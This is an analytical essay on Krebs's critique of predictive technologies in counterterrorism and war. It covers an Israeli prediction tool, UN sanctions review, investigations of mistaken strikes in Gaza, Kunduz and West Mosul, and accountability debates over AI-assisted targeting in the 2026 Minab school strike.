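Formally, this was a juridical case about past acts, and a lawyer could argue about whether the posts were incitement. But the ISA had apparently picked Sohaib out because of a prediction. The indictment did not mention it, and his lawyer learned of it only because the judge inadvertently revealed it. Ramati found that the military courts doubted whether incitement was the right charge in such cases, yet approved the plea bargains that sent people to prison. The authorities also began to use administrative detention orders, lasting four to twelve months, instead of prosecution. This is close to the shift that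 Krebs describes, except that here the juridical stage already rested partly on prediction.

A court that examined the tool would have found much to question. The ISA built it from the records of 149 people behind 138 attacks between October 2015 and January 2016. It also tried to interview attackers to learn which signs mattered, but only 22 had survived, and only five of those had hurt anyone. One interviewee had walked up to a checkpoint, put a knife on the ground and raised his hands because he wanted to go to prison. The training data mixed stabbings, shootings and car attacks, which other researchers associate with different kinds of people.

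Former ISA officers told Ramati that the system sent the same number of warnings whether the area was tense or calm. A tool that tracked danger should have sent fewer in calm periods. Ramati concludes that the system probably did little more than rank public Facebook posts by a few search terms. He found no evidence that it identified attackers or reduced violence, although a senior intelligence officer had written that it prevented tens of attacks every month.

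Ramati's account has limits. He had represented defendants in these courts, and he had to infer which indictments came from the tool because none mentioned it. He also had to sue the army for data and win twice, the second time in the Supreme Court, which a detainee with a few months to serve could hardly do.

Germany's RADAR-iTE should be easier to review because it is a questionnaire. A lawyer who obtained the form could check each answer, show that some were false and recalculate the rating. ICCT warns that states defend predictive systems as more objective than people, who have emotional biases. A standard form does make officers more consistent, but they still choose the answers, and they can be consistently wrong if the questions are bad.

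### Can courts get review back?

The history of the UN sanctions list is the best evidence that they can. The Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measure against him because he had had no chance to answer the case. The EU then gave him a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again, holding that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The EU had produced no evidence for the allegations, which Kadi had answered in detail.

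By then the UN had already taken Kadi off its list after a review by the Ombudsperson, who talks to the listed person and asks governments for information. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee reject it or one of them refers it to the Council. Dozens of people have been removed from the list after such reviews.

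This is a serious reply to Krebs because it happened inside the system she blames for lowering standards. But it was slow, and Kadi spent eleven years on the list. The Ombudsperson also handles only the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list, not national watchlists. And Kadi could answer the allegations against him because they were mostly about things he had supposedly done. If courts applied the same test to a risk score, a government would probably have to show facts about the person's conduct as well as the score. That would protect people like Sohaib, but it would also prevent governments from acting against someone whose only suspicious feature is the score, which is where predictive tools are most useful.

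In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), the American law professor Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box", in which a military conducts operations that outsiders can hardly oversee and uses algorithms whose predictions are hard to explain. She argues that, before a dispute arises, the military should disclose how, when and why it uses predictive algorithms and on what legal basis. She also argues that it should learn from the criminal courts, which have already had to deal with such tools.

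Disclosure of this kind would give a judge some of the figures needed in the screening example, but it would not tell a particular person why the system picked him. The criminal courts have not solved that problem either. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence even though the company behind a risk score used at sentencing kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that a score must not determine the sentence.

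Kathleen McKendrick, who wrote the Chatham House paper on prediction, argues that using AI in counterterrorism is "not inherently wrong" and proposes conditions under which a liberal democracy could use it legitimately. She thinks good predictions might reduce human bias and spare most of the population unnecessary intrusion. Krebs's own study gives this position some support, because the alternative to an algorithm is often a secret report and a twenty-minute hearing, and a well-tested tool with published error rates could be better. But the ISA's tool, as Ramati describes it, put hundreds of thousands of Palestinians under surveillance rather than sparing most people intrusion, and dozens went to prison as a result.

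## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what would Krebs change?

A prisoner can petition a court, but survivors of a mistaken airstrike usually depend on an investigation by the army that carried it out. Krebs's third problem, which she calls an accountability gap, concerns how such investigations end. According to the publisher's summary of *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making*, wrong decisions often "remain unaccounted for" because people blame technology for human decisions that it only assisted. Krebs's main evidence is the three strikes in Gaza, Kunduz and West Mosul that she discusses in her 2021 essay on preventive counterterrorism.

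| Strike | What went wrong | What investigators blamed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Samouni house, Gaza, 2009 (21 dead) | Israeli forces took firewood for rocket launchers | A misreading of a grainy drone image | No criminal or disciplinary proceedings |
| Doctors Without Borders hospital, Kunduz, 2015 (42 dead) | An American gunship crew took the hospital for another building | Human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment | Discipline for 16 people, no criminal case |
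| House in West Mosul, 2017 (2 dead) | Unpublished | Nothing | The Australian military declared the strike lawful |

### One clear case out of three

The Gaza case fits the claim best. On 4 January 2009, Israeli soldiers ordered members of the Al-Samouni family to leave their homes and gather in one house. About 100 people, mostly women and children, were there by noon. The next morning, five men went outside to fetch firewood for baking bread. A projectile killed two of them, and within five minutes two or three more projectiles hit the house and killed another 19 people. A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded that Israel had intentionally attacked civilians and that this might be a crime against humanity.

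The Israeli military did not dispute these events but attributed them to the misread image. Goldstone accepted this explanation in a *Washington Post* article in April 2011 and withdrew his conclusion. Krebs writes that the suggestion of a technology-related error was enough for him to find the Israeli decision-makers blameless. This slightly overstates his position, because he also wrote that an officer was under investigation and that he expected Israel to act if the officer had been negligent. The other three members of the mission stood by their report. Israeli authorities nevertheless cited the article as proof that the whole report was false and biased.

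A misread image is a good defense against the charge that the attack was deliberate, but it does not rule out carelessness. Soldiers had sent the family to that house, and the ground battalion had passed on information about the order. Krebs objects that the investigators did not explain why someone misread the image, or say whether anyone had considered other information or estimated how many civilians might die. Military prosecutors closed the case in May 2012 after finding neither intent nor criminal negligence.

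Kunduz is a weaker example because the American investigators put human errors first, as Krebs's own 2023 article reports. In 2021 she had written that nobody faced criminal charges because investigators attributed the attack mainly to technical malfunctions. The gunship took off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or a complete list of protected sites, and an equipment failure left it unable to send video or electronic messages. It then took defensive measures that made its targeting less accurate, so the coordinates led the crew to an empty field.

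The crew searched nearby for a large building and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. The navigator questioned the mismatch. The sensor operator went back to the original coordinates and this time found the right building. Unsure which building to attack, the crew asked for a description and learned that the target had an arch-shaped gate. The hospital's gate had a covered overhang, and after some discussion the crew decided it matched the description.

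General Joseph Votel, who then led US Central Command, gave a different reason for the lack of criminal charges. He said in April 2016 that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but not intentionally, and that the term "war crime" usually applies only to intentional acts. So the lack of intent, more than the failed equipment, apparently kept the case out of the criminal courts.

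The Australian military acknowledged that its guided bomb had killed two civilians and injured two children in West Mosul, but it identified no faulty action or process and did not publish the cause of the error. Nobody blamed a machine, and outsiders can't tell whether a person, a sensor or bad luck was responsible. The case is good evidence of secrecy, but it offers little evidence either way on whether people use technology as an excuse.

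People can also use psychology as an excuse. The investigators of the 2021 Kabul strike blamed confirmation bias and found no violation of the law. In an essay for West Point's Lieber Institute, Krebs calls such explanations a step forward, "but not necessarily in the right direction", because they can excuse an error without leading anyone to change the practices behind it.

### Is the gap in the law?

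If a scout with binoculars had mistaken the firewood for rocket launchers, military prosecutors might well have closed that case too, because courts judge a commander on the information available at the time, whatever tool it came from. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general tried for the destruction of houses and supplies in northern Norway in 1944. He had expected a major Russian attack. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted him of this charge, holding that a faulty conclusion was not criminal if the facts as they appeared to him justified the action.

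Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, too, an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm is a war crime only if the attacker knew at launch that it would. If an honest mistake is lawful with or without a drone, Krebs may be blaming technology for a gap in accountability that the law created.

But the rule covers what a commander should have found out as well as what he knew. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person", making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. In Gaza, asking what the commander should have found out leads to the ground battalion. Existing law allowed the investigators to pursue this question, so at least part of the gap comes from how they applied the law.

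Krebs (2021), in *The Invisible Frames Affecting Wartime Investigations*, argues that this happens because legal concepts and metaphors influence which facts investigators look for. Her main example of a metaphor is the "fog of war", according to Buis (2022) in *International Law's Invisible Frames Symposium*. Because uncertainty is supposedly a natural part of fighting, investigators tend to accept gaps in a commander's knowledge instead of asking how they arose or filling them in afterwards.

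Krebs describes a "law-fulfilling prophecy", in which a commander's prediction that an attack will kill few civilians makes the attack lawful. Investigators later find the attack lawful because of that prediction, and the actual number of deaths hardly matters. Her main case is Israel's killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh in Gaza in 2002. The attack also killed 13 civilians, eight of them children. An Israeli commission concluded in 2011 that faulty intelligence had kept the planners from foreseeing the harm, and it found no crime.

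Buis mostly agrees with Krebs, but he argues that commanders who act in good faith should not have to fear being judged by facts that emerged only later. Krebs replied in a comment under his article that criminal investigations should still center on what the decision-maker knew. Her purpose in evaluating outcomes is to improve how armies establish facts and assess risks. In *Above the law*, she proposes keeping the protection for individuals but making any gap between expected and actual outcomes "a core focus" of investigations.

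This could be useful even if no commander did anything wrong. In an invented example, an air force carries out 200 strikes and estimates a 2% risk of killing civilians in each, so it should expect about four strikes to kill civilians. If investigators visit the sites and find civilian deaths at 20 of them, the estimates were almost certainly too low, although every commander may have reasonably relied on the estimate he was given.

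Investigators can't learn this from a single strike. People also tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly, a bias Krebs acknowledges. The comparison therefore works best if investigators also examine strikes that seemed to go well, and if they don't rely only on aerial images, where they may miss the same people the drone missed.

Krebs answers Buis's objection, but her reply also weakens her original complaint. If individuals should keep their protection for honest mistakes, the lack of a criminal trial after Gaza or Kunduz doesn't by itself show that accountability failed. She can still complain that the military learned too little or hid what it learned. By this standard, the Australian investigation of West Mosul did badly, while the American investigation of Kunduz did fairly well, since the US military published a detailed though redacted report and disciplined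 people.

### Seven remedies

Krebs makes her recommendations in her two 2021 essays, *Above the law*, and the chapter. Most address the first problem, hidden guesswork. She wants armies to show decision-makers each tool's limits and blind spots. In Gaza, an analyst could have warned that the image was too grainy to tell firewood from a rocket launcher.

Analysts should also pass on disagreements about what an image shows, instead of a single agreed answer. In the Lieber essay, Krebs adds a review in which other agencies would propose alternative interpretations, like the "red teams" some organisations use to attack their own conclusions. At Kunduz, the crew had found two possible buildings and the navigator had doubts, but when they asked for final approval, nobody realised they were describing a different building from the one the ground troops wanted them to attack. A message saying that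 they had found two possible targets might have prevented the attack.

A third proposal is to routinely compare images with other sources and to make those sources harder to overlook. This might have helped in both Gaza and Kabul, where relevant information existed but did not change the decision. Krebs also wants better training on the limits of sensors, the biases they can trigger and the dehumanizing effects of looking at people from above. Training is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, but it is also the easiest to overrate, because someone who knows what confirmation bias is may still misread an image, especially if a superior wants an answer within minutes.

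To address the accountability gap, Krebs also proposes that investigators examine how people and machines worked together, and that the organisation answer for failures that involve technology. She argues that people will identify their own errors more readily if they don't fear retaliation. This continues her earlier research at Stanford. According to *Reports on war crimes should use language*, an article from the university's security centre, CISAC, she thought that international fact-finding reports suffered from legal jargon and a counterproductive culture of blame.

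Civil aviation gives some support to this approach. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially, and accident investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame. But these investigators don't work for the airline, and they normally publish what they find. An army that investigates itself in secret could stop blaming individuals without gaining the openness that makes this worthwhile.

Krebs gives the least attention to the second problem, weak legal review. In the most relevant recommendation, Krebs only asks the UN Security Council to consider how its sanctions practice affects the battlefield. The Council could do that without giving listed people any more evidence than before.

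The other remedies also don't give a person a way to refute the avatar. A red team might argue on the person's behalf, a bit like a special advocate in a secret hearing, but it would work for the government and might never speak to them. Krebs's proposals would probably improve decisions more than they would protect the rights of the people affected.

### Who would enforce them?

Krebs writes that these ideas need further development, and the largest gap is enforcement. She doesn't say who would check that analysts pass on their doubts, or how much disagreement should stop a strike. She also leaves open how transparency would work when a sensor's capabilities are secret. Armies could give commanders a complete list of blind spots while telling courts and victims nothing.

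"Organisational responsibility" is similarly open, and could mean anything from new training to compensation for victims. States are already liable when their forces violate the law of armed conflict, but a reasonable mistake may not be a violation. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual was criminally to blame. A similar rule for drone-assisted decisions would give armies a financial reason to prevent errors, but also to hide them.

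In August 2022, the US Department of Defense published a fairly ambitious plan to reduce civilian harm, which included measures against confirmation bias and other causes of mistaken identification. The plan required military departments and intelligence organisations to review the training of imagery analysts. However, Krebs notes that the department's 2023 revision of its law of war manual lists visual identification by surveillance platforms as a possible precaution for verifying a target. A visual check is usually better than none, but listing it as a precaution encourages armies to treat images as the solution to uncertainty.

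In November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, also endorsed a declaration in Dublin on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised to collect and publish data on civilian harm "where feasible and appropriate". Such data would help people compare expected with actual outcomes, but the declaration isn't binding.

The American plan then lost political support. Congress had required a centre for civilian protection in 2022, but newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon was moving to close it, along with the office responsible for the plan. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and build an "AI-first" force. In September 2026, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* described the civilian-protection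 office as "gutted". The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said Pentagon investigators had found staffing cuts among the causes of the strike.

### Data, people or software?

The strike hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that it killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. The argument over blame is similar to the ones Krebs describes, although this was a war between states rather than a counterterrorism operation.

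The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the relevant computer systems did not share information and the note went unseen. In March 2026, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with outdated information. The Pentagon investigators later included over-reliance on AI among the causes.

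Citing American reports, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 wrote in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If both accounts are accurate, staff relied on a check that the software's maker says it was not responsible for. Similarly, in Kunduz, the gunship's system could have warned the crew that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the list had not fully loaded. In both cases, the lack of a warning meant much less than it seemed to. Blaming only the data or only the software overlooks whoever should have made sure the check existed.

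Krebs wants investigators to find this kind of organisational failure, and the Pentagon's investigators seem to have found it, but the public knows about it only through leaks. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released its review on 20 September, when Erfan wrote about it.

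The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Krebs's remarks on AI targeting are older and more general. In 2021 she noted that Australia was investing another 115 million dollars in a combat drone with an AI targeting system, and called for better ways to integrate such tools into human decisions. In *Above the law*, she points out that people design and train the software that interprets images, so it still contains human judgment. Her proposal to disclose a tool's limits would therefore have to apply to the developers of a targeting model, because a commander who sees only its recommendation can't know what they left out.
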